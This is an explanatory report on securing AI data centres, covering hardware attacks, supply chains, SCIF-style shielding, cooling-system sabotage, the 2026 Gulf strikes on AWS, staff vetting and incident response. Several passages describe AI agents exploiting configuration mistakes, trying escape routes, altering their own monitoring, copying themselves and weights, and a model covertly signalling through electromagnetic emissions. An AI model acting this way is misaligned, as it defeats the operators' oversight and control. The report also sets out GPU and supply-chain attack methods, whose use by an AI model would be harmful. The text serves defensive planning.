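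For a year, switching on error-correcting code (ECC) was enough to stop the known attacks. ECC stores extra bits alongside the data so that the memory can repair small errors. Switching it on was worth doing because a later attack, GPUBreach, used flipped bits to take control of the whole system. In September 2026, *GPUThor* (2026) showed that a less regular pattern of accesses can cause more flips and exploit GPUs even when ECC is switched on.

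An attacker has to run code on the GPU, so the risk to an AI data centre depends on who can do that. Somebody who only sends questions to a chatbot normally cannot, but customers who rent fractions of one accelerator can. The A6000 uses a different type of memory from the largest AI accelerators, so the 80% figure does not directly apply to them. ECC is still worth having, but a sensitive site should give each customer whole accelerators. Weights do not change during inference, so the operator can also recompute their hash every hour and reload the model if it differs.

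Even when a customer has a whole accelerator to itself, its data can remain in memory when the next customer starts using the hardware. In Nvidia's protected mode, the GPU can delete its temporary keys and wipe its memory before the rest of the server can access that memory again. Outside this mode, the operator has to arrange for the memory to be wiped. A simple test is to fill the memory with a known pattern, end the job, and search for the pattern from a new customer's account. The same test should cover the server's main memory and local disks, where fragments of questions and documents also collect.

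Silent data corruption, in which a defective chip miscalculates without reporting an error, can look just like sabotage. Guo and Tomlinson recommend software checks, tests of suspect hardware and redundancy, and cite Google as a company that combines them. Repeating every calculation on a second chip would double the computation. Repeating 1% of the steps would add about 1% and soon expose a chip that constantly makes errors, but it would have only a 1% chance of catching an error that happens once.

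When a checkpoint is bad, the operator can go back to the last good one and repeat the same steps on different chips. If the result is correct this time, the original hardware was probably at fault. If the same damage appears again, the cause is probably in the data or the software, and someone may have put it there. This test works only if the software gives identical results on every run. Engineers have to arrange that, because accelerators often add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. Staff should also keep a suspect chip for examination instead of sending it straight back for a refund.

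Newer hardware may make such faults easier to find. According to an Nvidia article reprinted by WWT, the company's Rubin chips can test themselves without stopping work.

### Checking suppliers, parts and outside models

Every check so far depends on trusting the chipmaker, and attestation fails if someone altered the chip before it was given an identity. Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply chain for AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured, because demand has grown faster than precautions.

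The first step is to inventory the parts. WilmerHale advises developers to establish where the equipment for power, cooling, control, security and networking comes from, along with its firmware. That means asking who designed, assembled and programmed each item, who updates and services it, and who ultimately owns the supplier. A cooling controller built in a friendly country may receive its updates from a hostile one. The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, also calls for the main contractor's security terms to pass down to its subcontractors, with checks reaching fourth- and fifth-tier suppliers.

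In the United States, Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 bars federal agencies from buying certain telecommunications and video equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision and other Chinese companies, and from contracting with firms that use it. Starting in December 2027, Section 5949 of the act for 2023 will bar agencies from buying certain electronics that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers. A private hospital network with no federal contracts can adopt the same lists voluntarily. These bans address suppliers that a hostile state can give orders to, but they do not help when that state tampers with a trusted company's product on its way to the customer.

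Inspection is meant to catch such tampering. Thiergart and colleagues call for X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests on critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards. They also want the buyer to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that memory isolation works, attestation reports are valid, and the chips reject unsigned firmware.

Random sampling can find a bad batch but will probably miss a single planted device. If 1% of a delivery of 10,000 accelerators has been altered, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered device. If only one has been altered, the chance falls to 3%. A buyer can make it harder to plant a device in a sensitive site by ordering for several sites at once and choosing at random, after delivery, which machines go there.

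Operators need an inventory of their software too. In December 2022, attackers slipped a malicious component called torchtriton into the supply chain of PyTorch, one of the most widely used tools for building AI. In 2024, a criminal group called NullBulge poisoned code on Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites where developers share their work. With a list of every component, known as a software bill of materials, an operator can find out within minutes whether it has the affected version. The G7 countries have published guidance on such lists for AI. The list does not show that a component is safe, so a careful operator installs software only from its own store of tested versions.

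A downloaded model deserves the same suspicion. The hospital service in the earlier example runs an open-weight model, and its operator can check that the file is unaltered by comparing its hash with the one the developer published. As with a signed checkpoint, a match does not rule out poisoned training data. Some file formats can also contain programs that run when the model loads, so the operator should accept only formats that store only numbers.

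No current method reliably detects poisoned data, so some will get through. Thiergart and colleagues suggest recording which version of the detection software screened each dataset. When a better detector arrives, staff can rescreen the old data and identify which models were trained on any poisoned data they find.

### What SL5 asks of a chip

The SL5 Standard sets the most demanding published requirements for accelerators. Current products meet some of them.

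| Requirement | What Nvidia's accelerators offer |
|---|---|
| A unique identity and a protected store for keys | Available since Hopper |
| Firmware runs only if the manufacturer signed it | Available since Hopper |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | No on Hopper; up to eight GPUs on Blackwell; a rack of 72 on Vera Rubin |
| The accelerator controls access to its own memory | On Blackwell, this depends on the processor |
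| Every program is signed, down to single operations | On Blackwell, code checks also depend on the processor |
| Tamper protection wherever data is readable | Sophisticated physical attacks excluded |
| Protection against harmful combinations of permitted operations | Missing |

Dependence on the processor is the most worrying gap, because the 2025 attacks broke the processor's protection. An accelerator that controlled its own memory could keep the weights safe even if the rest of the server were compromised. Under the SL5 Standard, data would arrive encrypted from its origin, and the accelerator would cut off the server's access before decrypting the data.

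The last row of the table needs explaining. An intruder who controls the server could copy the weights out by running permitted operations in a particular order, even if each operation is harmless by itself. Thiergart and colleagues see two possible solutions. A research design called Ascend-CC makes the chip's firmware check that operations run in an approved sequence, and also means that the owner no longer has to trust the processor. It is named after Huawei's Ascend chips, which an American agency could hardly buy, but other chipmakers could copy the idea. The alternative is to merge many operations into one larger program and verify it as a whole. This requires nothing from the chipmaker, so a buyer could start now, but engineers would have to repeat the work whenever the model's design changed.

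Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, closes part of the gap. VentureBeat describes it as the first to extend confidential computing across a whole rack of processors, accelerators and links, and Nvidia says it is in full production. This is an improvement for an inference service that fits in one rack. But a training run on 20,000 accelerators would fill about 280 racks, and the buyer has to ask what protects the traffic between them. Nvidia also designed the processors in these racks, so the buyer relies on one supplier for almost everything, which conflicts with the SL5 Standard's advice to use several where possible.

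Engineers have to design the missing features into the silicon before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, because buyers cannot add them later. Intel, for example, has been unable to repair its memory encryption. If a chip takes three years from first design to delivery in quantity, the chipmaker would need the requirements by early 2027 for a facility that opens in early 2030. The SL5 Task Force, whose own target is 2028 or 2029, lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist by then.

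Chipmakers have no obvious commercial reason to build a chip that erases itself when someone opens the package. Nertney and Mandakolathur present confidential computing as an answer to privacy laws and to companies' wish to share data. Customers with those needs mostly worry about software attacks, and few would pay for such a chip. Governments that want one will probably have to combine their orders and pay for part of the design. Until such chips are available, the operator has to protect the weights by controlling who can open a rack.

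## Securing the building, its power and cooling, and the staff

Anyone who can open a rack can fit an interposer, remove a disk or plug in a modem, so the protections covered so far also depend on walls, locks and employees. NIST has published very little on securing these in AI data centres, because Guo and Tomlinson leave them, and the power and cooling controls, to a companion effort.

The latest public sign of that effort is the agenda NIST (2026) published for the July 2026 workshop. It lists a discussion group on construction, power, and physical and personnel security, led by two people from the Defense Department's supercomputing programme. It also lists talks by Tomlinson on a framework for an AI data centre security standard and by Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force on "AI705", a proposed adaptation of the American rules for SCIFs. NIST does not appear to have published a draft on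 any of this by early December, so for now buyers have to use rules written for offices that handle secrets, industrial plants and security clearances.

### Rooms built for secrets

Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), in effect since 2010, sets binding rules for American sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the secure offices used for compartmented intelligence. Builders work from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020). The intelligence fine-tuning site needs a SCIF, but the defence cluster's Secret documents do not require one unless they include compartmented intelligence. A private developer may follow the same rules voluntarily, and the SL5 Standard calls for a subset of them.

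Thiergart and colleagues summarise the requirements. The walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier that also muffles speech. Windows are allowed only where a safety code demands them, and pipes, ducts and cables that pass through the barrier must leave it intact. Sensors cover the entrances and detect movement inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secrets are locked in approved containers, and within five if they are not. A running server cannot be locked in a safe, so an AI data centre presumably has to meet the five-minute limit, which means keeping guards on site.

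The draft calls these rooms Red Zones. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors where the system checks each person before the second door opens. Cables carrying traffic out of a weight enclave run through hardened, alarmed conduit even when the traffic is encrypted.

### Signals that leak through walls

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, and someone with a sensitive receiver nearby can sometimes recover data from them. Fluctuations on the power line can also reveal information. The US government uses the name TEMPEST for both its work on this problem and the protective measures, which include metal shielding, filters on the power supply and a ban on wireless devices.

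The SL5 Standard adds shielded racks inside the shielded room. It specifies 100 decibels of protection, which would cut the power of an escaping signal to one ten-billionth. Thiergart and colleagues give a second reason for the racks: an advanced AI model might deliberately vary a machine's emissions to send messages out.

Shielding matters most for small secrets, such as encryption keys. If an attacker could recover one bit per second from a receiver, a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes, but a terabyte of model weights would take about 250,000 years. An attacker with the key would still need a copy of the encrypted data.

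The Foundation for American Innovation found that data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against these leaks outside classified settings. That gap hardly matters for the hospital service, because criminals who want patient records have much easier ways to get them than using radio equipment outside the building.

### A SCIF the size of a power station's customer

A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) is often an office suite, whereas an AI data centre could hold 100 megawatts of computing equipment. If each rack of 72 accelerators draws 130 kilowatts, that is about 770 racks and 55,000 accelerators. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, and removing it with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius requires a flow of about 2.4 tonnes per second. The water crosses the electromagnetic shield on its way in and out, through pipes that the builders have to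 seal electrically as well as physically. The power lines need filters that can handle 100 megawatts.

The builder could shield the whole hall, individual rooms or individual racks. Shielding the whole hall requires the fewest openings, but one badly fitted door can expose everything inside. With shielded racks, a fault exposes much less, but there are 770 doors to maintain, and technicians will open some of them every day.

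There seems to be no public estimate of what this would cost at such a size. Thiergart and colleagues do not give one, and they leave open whether racks need the full 100 decibels and whether each enclave needs its own rack, room or building, which could change the cost enormously. Whether converting an existing SCIF would save money may also depend on which version of the rules it meets. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, wrote that under newer requirements, radio shielding must be built into the walls, ceilings and doors, and that many existing SCIFs would need a complete rebuild.

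The buyer can reduce the cost by first working out how many racks will ever hold classified data. An experienced builder of sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) could price the intelligence site's single room. A buyer who wants 100 megawatts of capacity under these rules should pay for a trial hall before committing to the rest.

### Attacks through the power and cooling

The pumps, chillers, switches and generators are controlled by their own computers, known as operational technology. An intruder who takes over these computers can stop the facility without accessing a server. In October 2026, attackers compromised refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until the affected shops had to throw away stock, according to WilmerHale. A data centre's cooling controllers do much the same job.

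| What an intruder could do | Likely result | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the pumps or shut a valve | Chips slow down, then switch off | A separate temperature switch that cuts power to the racks; a reserve of cold water |
| Chill the water too far | Moisture condenses on the electronics | A lower limit that nobody can change over the network |
| Open and close circuit breakers at the wrong moment | Damage to generators or other heavy equipment | Protective relays with no network connection |
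| Send false readings to the control room | Staff notice the fault too late | Gauges that staff read on the equipment itself |
| Set off the fire system or unlock doors | Water damage, an evacuation or a way in | Fire and door systems separate from the cooling controls |

Damaging equipment is worse than stopping it because replacements for large electrical parts can take many months to arrive. In a US government test in 2007, engineers wrecked a diesel generator by sending badly timed commands to its breakers.

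Manual control, a common fallback, is too slow for the first minute after a cooling pump stops. If a 130-kilowatt rack contains 50 litres of water, the water warms by about 0.6 degrees a second, or 30 degrees in under a minute, before anyone can walk to a valve. A simple hard-wired switch must therefore cut the load first, and staff can then use hand-operated valves and breakers to restore cooling. A tank of cold water can give them more time, but ten minutes of cooling for the 100-megawatt site would need about 1,400 cubic metres, more than half an Olympic swimming pool. The operator should rehearse manual control at least twice a year with the control network switched off, because staff who have only used a screen may not know which valve to turn.

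The control network needs the same kind of separation as the management network, with no route to the internet or the computing network and only a data diode for outgoing readings. It is safest for a supplier's engineers to change settings on site. Main and backup chillers should use different makes of controller where possible, so that one flaw cannot disable both.

Some designers want to bring the two networks closer together. NIST's workshop agenda includes a talk from Hewlett Packard Enterprise on AI agents that manage computing, liquid cooling and energy together. This could save a lot of electricity, but an intruder who took over the agent could run every accelerator at full power while turning the cooling down. A sensitive site could let the agent recommend settings and have an ordinary controller apply them within fixed limits.

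Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how far separate Red Zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression. For a service that must survive an attack, sharing them is a mistake, because two well-protected halls that depend on one chilled-water plant will both fail if that plant fails.

### The strikes in the Gulf

The March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centres, during the war with Iran, showed that an attacker can bypass security controls by hitting the building. Amazon confirmed the damage, and *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, saying it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

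Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are physically separate data centres meant to back each other up. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates and impaired one in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. The buildings suffered structural damage and lost power, and water from fire suppression caused more damage. Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments.

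A second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. At the end of that month, 37 services in the Emirates were still disrupted, and Amazon expected repairs to take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). In July, Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed the Bahrain site. That claim deserves some caution. Amazon had moved its operations out of the facility in early April, according to *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Morales, 2026).

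On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the Emirates' zones. It said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its backup arrangements could withstand (both statements quoted in Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or copying data while they still could. Six months after the strikes, Amazon was still working on the other two zones in the Emirates.

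Backup zones in one region work well when failures are independent. If each of three zones had a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing two or more would be only about 1 in 3,400. Losses from fires or power cuts may be nearly independent, but losses from an air campaign are not, since whoever can hit one building in a region can usually hit its neighbours.

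A second site should therefore be outside the reach of the same attack and should not share a power grid or water supply with the first. It also needs its own copy of the data. The customers who permanently lost data had kept it in one place, and they could have avoided this by storing a copy elsewhere, without a second set of accelerators. As a cheap first step, the intelligence site could keep encrypted drives in a distant accredited vault and store the keys somewhere else.

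Keeping the service running costs much more. Haranas quotes an Amazon partner who says AI computing capacity is scarce, and a region that can take over another region's websites may have no accelerators to spare. The defence cluster would have to reserve its standby machines in advance and guard the second copy of the weights as strictly as the first.

The Emirates is considering underground data centres, according to a headline in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Burying the racks would protect them against many weapons, but the heat still has to get out, and an attacker could target the cooling towers and power lines on the surface.

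### Who may touch the machines

Employees can do a great deal of damage. The SL5 Standard grades staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by how close they get to the most valuable model weights. Staff at every level complete a "Private SF-86", a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearance applicants.

| Level | What the employer does | What the employee accepts |
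|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits; SenL-1 staff are rescreened every 18 months | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees | A second person's approval for critical actions; notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews; intensive monitoring; rescreening every 13 months | Special rules for people who look after weights; restrictions after leaving |

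The March draft's use of these levels may prove unworkable. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Every place from which staff can reach the protected network is also a Red Zone, including an office in a city, so a researcher at SenL-3 would need a SenL-5 escort to work at a desk there. A later working text, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, ties vetting to unescorted access to weight enclaves, which is a more practical boundary.

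The two-person rule is expensive to staff. Suppose a large site has 24 hardware faults a day and each takes a pair of technicians two hours. The site then needs two pairs on duty at all times. Covering every shift takes about 20 employees, all vetted to the highest level.

The two-person rule also applies to commands. For operations on the weights, Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting a cryptographic secret between two people, at least one of them at SenL-5, so that neither can act alone. NIST's general guidance recommends rotating the pairs to make collusion harder, and warns that requiring two people can cause delays in an emergency. A sensible site would therefore require two people to copy a model but let one person shut down an overheating hall.

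Administrators' actions should go into a log that they cannot alter and that a separate team reads. According to NIST, there is compelling evidence that some insider crimes follow visible trouble at work, such as a long grievance or conflict with colleagues, so managers and the personnel department also need a way to report concerns to that team. They need legal advice too, because this kind of monitoring can easily become intrusive.

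### What a private employer cannot check

Governments can investigate people in ways that companies cannot. Government investigators can consult police and intelligence records that are closed to employers. Lying on the government's SF-86 is a federal crime, but an applicant who lies on a company's copy of the form will usually lose only the job. American law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors.

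Other laws limit what a company may use or collect. ACC Docket's *How Employers Can Mitigate Insider Threats* notes that federal credit-reporting law restricts the use of older information when an employer hires a background-check firm. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws. Illinois regulates the collection of fingerprints and face scans, which high-security doors often rely on.

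Foreign staff are even harder to vet, because much of their history is in another country's records. Thiergart and colleagues offer no settled way to vet them to an equivalent standard. Just Security argues against excluding foreign researchers and recommends technology control plans, which companies in other industries use to manage foreign employees' access to export-controlled technology. It also calls on the US administration to carry out its pledge to help private firms with vetting.

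The SL5 Task Force is developing two ways to vet staff, a formal partnership in which the government investigates them and the SenL system, which a company can run alone. The partnership gives stronger assurance but may need new legislation. A defence or intelligence buyer can instead require staff with government clearances. A private developer generally cannot obtain clearances without a government sponsor, so it should rely more on having staff work in pairs and on keeping logs, which still help when vetting has missed someone.

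### Microsoft's escorts

When someone without clearance has to work on a secret system, a cleared escort usually supervises them. The escort needs to understand the work well enough to tell whether a command repairs a server or opens it to an intruder. In July 2025, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain sensitive Defense Department cloud systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances supervised the engineers, but ProPublica found that the escorts often lacked the technical knowledge to police the work.

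The arrangement may not have broken the rules. Senator Tom Cotton wrote in a letter of 17 July that it "technically" met the requirement for US citizens to handle sensitive data (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025). Microsoft said the next day that it would stop using engineers in China for this work, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a two-week review (The Japan Times, 2025).

Microsoft said it had told the government about the arrangement. But the security plan that ProPublica obtained did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China, so an official who approved it could not have learned from it who was maintaining the system.

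Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain or access the department's systems, but when ProPublica asked, the department left open the continued use of escorted engineers based in other countries. In August it ended the Microsoft programme and told other contractors it expected the same of them (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems*). By September it had banned vendors from using personnel based in China, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). Microsoft said it would comply.

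A ban on one country does not fix the weakness in escorting, and the SL5 Standard also relies on escorts for visiting suppliers. A contract should require the operator to name every country from which anyone, including subcontractors' staff, writes, directs or approves commands. It should also require escorts to pass a practical test, such as stopping a harmful command that an inspector has hidden in a routine maintenance script.

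## Preparing for and responding to an incident

If an escort misses a harmful command and an intruder gets into a server, the outcome depends largely on decisions the operator made months earlier, such as how long to keep logs, who may stop a training run and whom to call.

NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61 revision 3, was published in April 2025 and is voluntary for private companies. It arranges its advice under the six functions of NIST's cybersecurity framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself, and lessons feed back into all six. *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026) points out that NIST wrote the guide for existing information systems, not for AI models whose behaviour can change while they run. The steps still apply to an AI data centre, but each needs some changes.

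### Deciding things in advance

In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) says that the teams that respond fastest to AI incidents know which accounts their AI systems use, already collect the right logs, and have worked out how to contain each part of the system. Saul, who runs the Amazon team that helps cloud customers through security incidents, adds that these teams have no more tools or people than the others.

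Many accounts are easy to overlook because they belong to software rather than people. The scheduler, each AI agent and the software that fetches documents all have their own accounts. When an intruder steals one, staff need to know what will stop working if they revoke it. Saul calls for every such account to have a human owner and a revocation procedure that staff have tested.

Somebody on the night shift also needs the authority to act. A site could let the shift leader halt work without calling anyone first, as long as the lost computing time is worth no more than $1 million. On a cluster of 10,000 accelerators at $3 an hour each, that would cover a halt of about 33 hours, long enough for senior people to arrive and take over.

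Finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, so *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into service. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The containment plan describes what to do with the system during the investigation. For the hospital service, this might mean restoring the previous version of the model, or switching the model off and having staff read the records themselves.

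Dividing responsibility is complicated when three organisations share a facility. If someone steals the developer's weights from the defence cluster, the developer will want to see the logs, but the logs contain Secret questions from military planners. NIST lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among its areas for future work, so for now the contract has to settle it. The contract should state who can order a shutdown, who pays for the lost computing, and which parts of the logs each party may read.

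Few organisations have updated their plans for AI incidents, according to *Thought for the week* (Hengesbaugh, 2026). Rehearsals help, and they should be difficult. SANS, which trains security staff, asks organisations whether they have ever rehearsed two serious incidents in the same week. This is relevant because a capable attacker might well cause a cooling fault to distract staff during a theft.

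### The October 2026 guidance

The most specific government advice on AI incidents is a set of ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The last column of the table gives examples of how an AI data centre could apply them.

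| Stage | Practices | What an operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Give each agent only the access its task needs; agree severity scores before anything happens |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Raise an alert on any unlisted address; set off a harmless test alarm each week |
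| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence; 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Save the agent's record of its actions; keep the off switch out of its reach |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Try the agent's escape route again after the repair |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly | Keep a tested list of security contacts at other organisations |

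Under the first practice, the agencies advise operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. This is a sensible assumption after Anthropic's test environments turned out to have an open internet connection. The agencies want operators to run agents on single-use machines where possible, restrict communication between agents, and send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. They single out channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. Operators should also have both people and AI systems test these controls, but use AI only where a stray agent could not harm critical systems.

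The second practice includes drills, outside auditors and a channel for other organisations to report that an agent has reached their systems. The agencies also define near-misses as events that could foreseeably have led to an incident. An agent's failed attempt to enter a restricted system is worth investigating, because the next agent may find a system that someone forgot to secure.

NSA (2026) calls the guidance particularly crucial for people who protect national security systems. The agency's announcement describes control incidents as significant actions outside the user's intent. That would include an agent obeying a hostile instruction hidden in a document, but the guidance's own definition excludes this case. Nobody can tell in the first hour whether an attacker was directing the agent, so the operator should start with the same procedure either way.

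### Noticing that something is wrong

Companies often find intruders by inspecting network traffic, but the traffic between accelerators is hard to inspect. The operator can instead watch the places where an attacker has to do something unusual. Few people or programs should read the checkpoint store, send commands over the management network or use the outbound link, so these are much easier to monitor.

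Engineers can also look for signs of tampering in the training loss, a measure of the model's error that should fall over time. A sudden jump may come from tampering, but a bad batch of data or a faulty chip can also cause one. A jump is therefore a reason to check the logs, but not enough evidence to accuse anyone.

A high-security site also has to keep its logs for longer than the average time it takes to detect an incident, which is the minimum Saul advises. The patient intruders of most concern to such a site can go undetected for much longer than average. Volt Typhoon stayed in some networks for five years. If a site recorded 10 million accesses a day at 500 bytes each, five years of logs would fill about nine terabytes, which is very little for a facility that stores dozens of model checkpoints.

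### Telling one kind of incident from another

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends that operators prepare a response plan for each type of AI incident. The taxonomy below covers five types that an AI data centre should be ready for.

| Incident | Signs | First actions |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Someone reads a checkpoint without approval; outbound traffic stays close to its limit; an encrypted drive is missing | Cut the outbound link; revoke the keys; count every copy |
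| Checkpoint tampering | A signature fails; someone uses the signing key at an odd time; the loss jumps after a restart | Stop automatic deletion; block the suspect files; repeat some training steps on different chips |
| Poisoned data | A dataset differs from its recorded hash; the model behaves strangely when it meets a certain phrase | Quarantine the data and every model trained on it; keep those models out of service |
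| Compromised management network | Unexplained BMC logins; firmware hashes that do not match; servers restart with no job scheduled | Disconnect the network from everything outside it; move to clean administrator machines; save firmware before replacing it |
| Agent acting outside its instructions | Requests to unlisted addresses; use of passwords its task does not need; attempts to change its monitoring | Block its network access and revoke its credentials; save its records; stop it and look for copies |

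Incident types overlap. An intruder on the management network can steal weights, alter checkpoints and delete the evidence of both, and staff would normally use that network to respond. It makes sense to check the management network first, whatever the alarm was about.

Staff will be inclined to treat a strange event as an accident, and at the intelligence site this could lead them to dismiss a real attack. Brennen cites an analysis of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 in which 95% did not involve an attacker. That figure is a reasonable starting point for an ordinary company but not for the intelligence site, because the incidents came from public media reports, which rarely cover successful thefts by intelligence services.

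During triage, responders also have to decide how serious the event is. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an AI system escaping human control should trigger an emergency response, so operators have to write their own. One possible rule is to bring in the senior responder within 15 minutes whenever someone reads the model weights without approval or an agent reaches an outside system, even if the cause looks innocent.

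### Containing it without doing more damage

Saul describes customers who improvise and do more harm than the attacker. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can leave a database half changed. Reverting to an older model can break services that depend on the new one. The remedy is a decision tree for each component that lists the options in order, the downsides of each, and the name of the person who can accept them.

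The AI Safety Institute sorts systems by whether operators can see what is going wrong and whether they can control it. Operators who have control but cannot see the cause tend to shut down far more than they need to. An attacker who wants an outage could exploit this by leaving a few alarming traces, so that the defenders switch off the facility themselves. The defence cluster should plan for this attack in particular.

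Sometimes it is better to watch an intruder for a while, because cutting off the one account that staff have found will warn the intruder to use another. Whether it is safe to wait depends on what the intruder is after. With a strict egress limit, stealing model weights takes days or longer, so watching for a few hours adds little risk. An intruder can steal a document in seconds, so if documents are at risk, staff should cut the connection immediately.

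Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of many resources before anyone detects it. The means of stopping an agent should therefore be outside the systems it can change. Crude physical controls, such as a switch that cuts power to the agent's racks or a cable that a guard can unplug, meet this requirement because an agent cannot edit them.

### Whether to halt 10,000 accelerators

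A hypothetical training run uses 10,000 accelerators that cost $3 an hour each, or $720,000 a day. Staff discover that somebody used the checkpoint-signing key without approval at 4 a.m. nearly five days ago. The run has restarted from a checkpoint since then, so it may be training an altered model. The last trusted checkpoint is five days old, and the run has 20 days left.

Halting for 72 hours to investigate costs $2.16 million. Returning to the old checkpoint costs $3.6 million, because the cluster must repeat five days of work. Training could also continue while a small team investigates on 500 additional accelerators, which would cost about $0.1 million for the same 72 hours. In that time, those accelerators could repeat 3.6 hours of the original run, or seven half-hour intervals between checkpoints. That is probably enough to test the period around the suspicious login, provided the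 software gives identical results each time.

| Choice | Cost if nobody tampered | Cost if somebody did |
|---|---|---|
| Halt for 72 hours and investigate | $2.16 million | $5.76 million |
| Return to the old checkpoint at once | $3.6 million | $3.6 million |
| Keep training and investigate alongside | $0.1 million | $5.9 million |
| Ignore it and finish the run | Nothing | $18 million, plus any harm the model does |

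The $18 million is the cost of repeating 25 days of training if the tampering is discovered at the end. On computing costs alone, halting is better than ignoring the problem once the chance of tampering exceeds 15%. If the corrupted model would also do $82 million of damage in service, the total loss would be $100 million and the threshold would fall to about 2%. For a model that helps to plan military operations, ignoring the problem is indefensible on any plausible estimate of the damage.

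Computing costs hardly ever justify halting a training run to investigate suspected tampering. Investigating while the run continues is much cheaper if the alarm is false, and costs nearly the same if it is real, because three days of idle machines cost as much as three days of wasted training. If staff are more than about 60% sure of tampering, returning to the old checkpoint at once is cheaper still.

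The best reason to halt training is that whoever obtained the signing key may still have access, and three more days of training would give them more time to copy the weights or delete logs. An intruder who remains could also alter the old checkpoint as soon as the run returns to it. If the operator cannot quickly confirm that the intruder is out, it should halt. Otherwise, it should keep training, mark every new checkpoint as suspect, and keep these checkpoints out of service until the investigation ends.

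These figures apply to a model that is not yet in use. If the suspect model is already answering doctors' questions, its next answer may cause harm, so the operator should immediately revert to an earlier version whose hash still matches.

### Keeping the evidence

AI clusters destroy evidence during normal operation. When a machine fails, the scheduler restarts the job and overwrites the memory. A retention rule like the one for the intelligence site deletes most checkpoints within a day. In many incidents, staff should therefore start by running a single command that suspends deletion and automatic restarts on the affected machines, and they should rehearse doing so.

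It is more practical to copy all the memory of the few machines closest to an incident, and collect logs and firmware hashes from the rest, than to copy the memory of every machine. If 10,000 accelerators are in 1,250 servers with two terabytes of main memory each, a full copy would be 2.5 petabytes. Saving it at ten gigabytes per second would take about 69 hours, almost all of a 72-hour halt.

Investigating an AI incident also requires evidence not needed for an ordinary one, such as the exact model version, the order in which the training data arrived and the agent's record of its decisions. Without this evidence, investigators may be unable to reproduce the failure. Confidential computing prevents even the operator's own investigators from reading protected memory, so the software inside the protected area has to record its actions and send the records out during normal operation.

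Brennen lists chain of custody, a written record of who held each piece of evidence and when, among the topics that a response policy should cover. SANS suggests judging the evidence by whether the operator could use it to prove that nobody altered its files, or could only report finding no sign of alteration. The checkpoint signatures can supply that proof only if the attacker never had the signing key.

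### Classified sites

Outside incident responders may not be able to enter a classified site without security clearances, which can take months to obtain. The operator should therefore contract a response firm in advance and have several named people cleared, including for any compartments the site handles.

Investigating an incident is harder at the intelligence fine-tuning site, because perhaps a dozen people have access to its material and the most dangerous attacker is probably one of them. The investigation needs a leader who is outside the team but already has the same access. If the agency waits until an incident to choose that person, the suspect will learn from the request for access that an investigation has begun.

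Evidence normally cannot leave the site, so staff there need their own forensic equipment, with enough storage to hold copies of the data on affected machines. The site has to treat that equipment as classified once staff have used it. A suspect accelerator cannot go back to the manufacturer for analysis, so one of the manufacturer's engineers may have to examine it on site, under escort.

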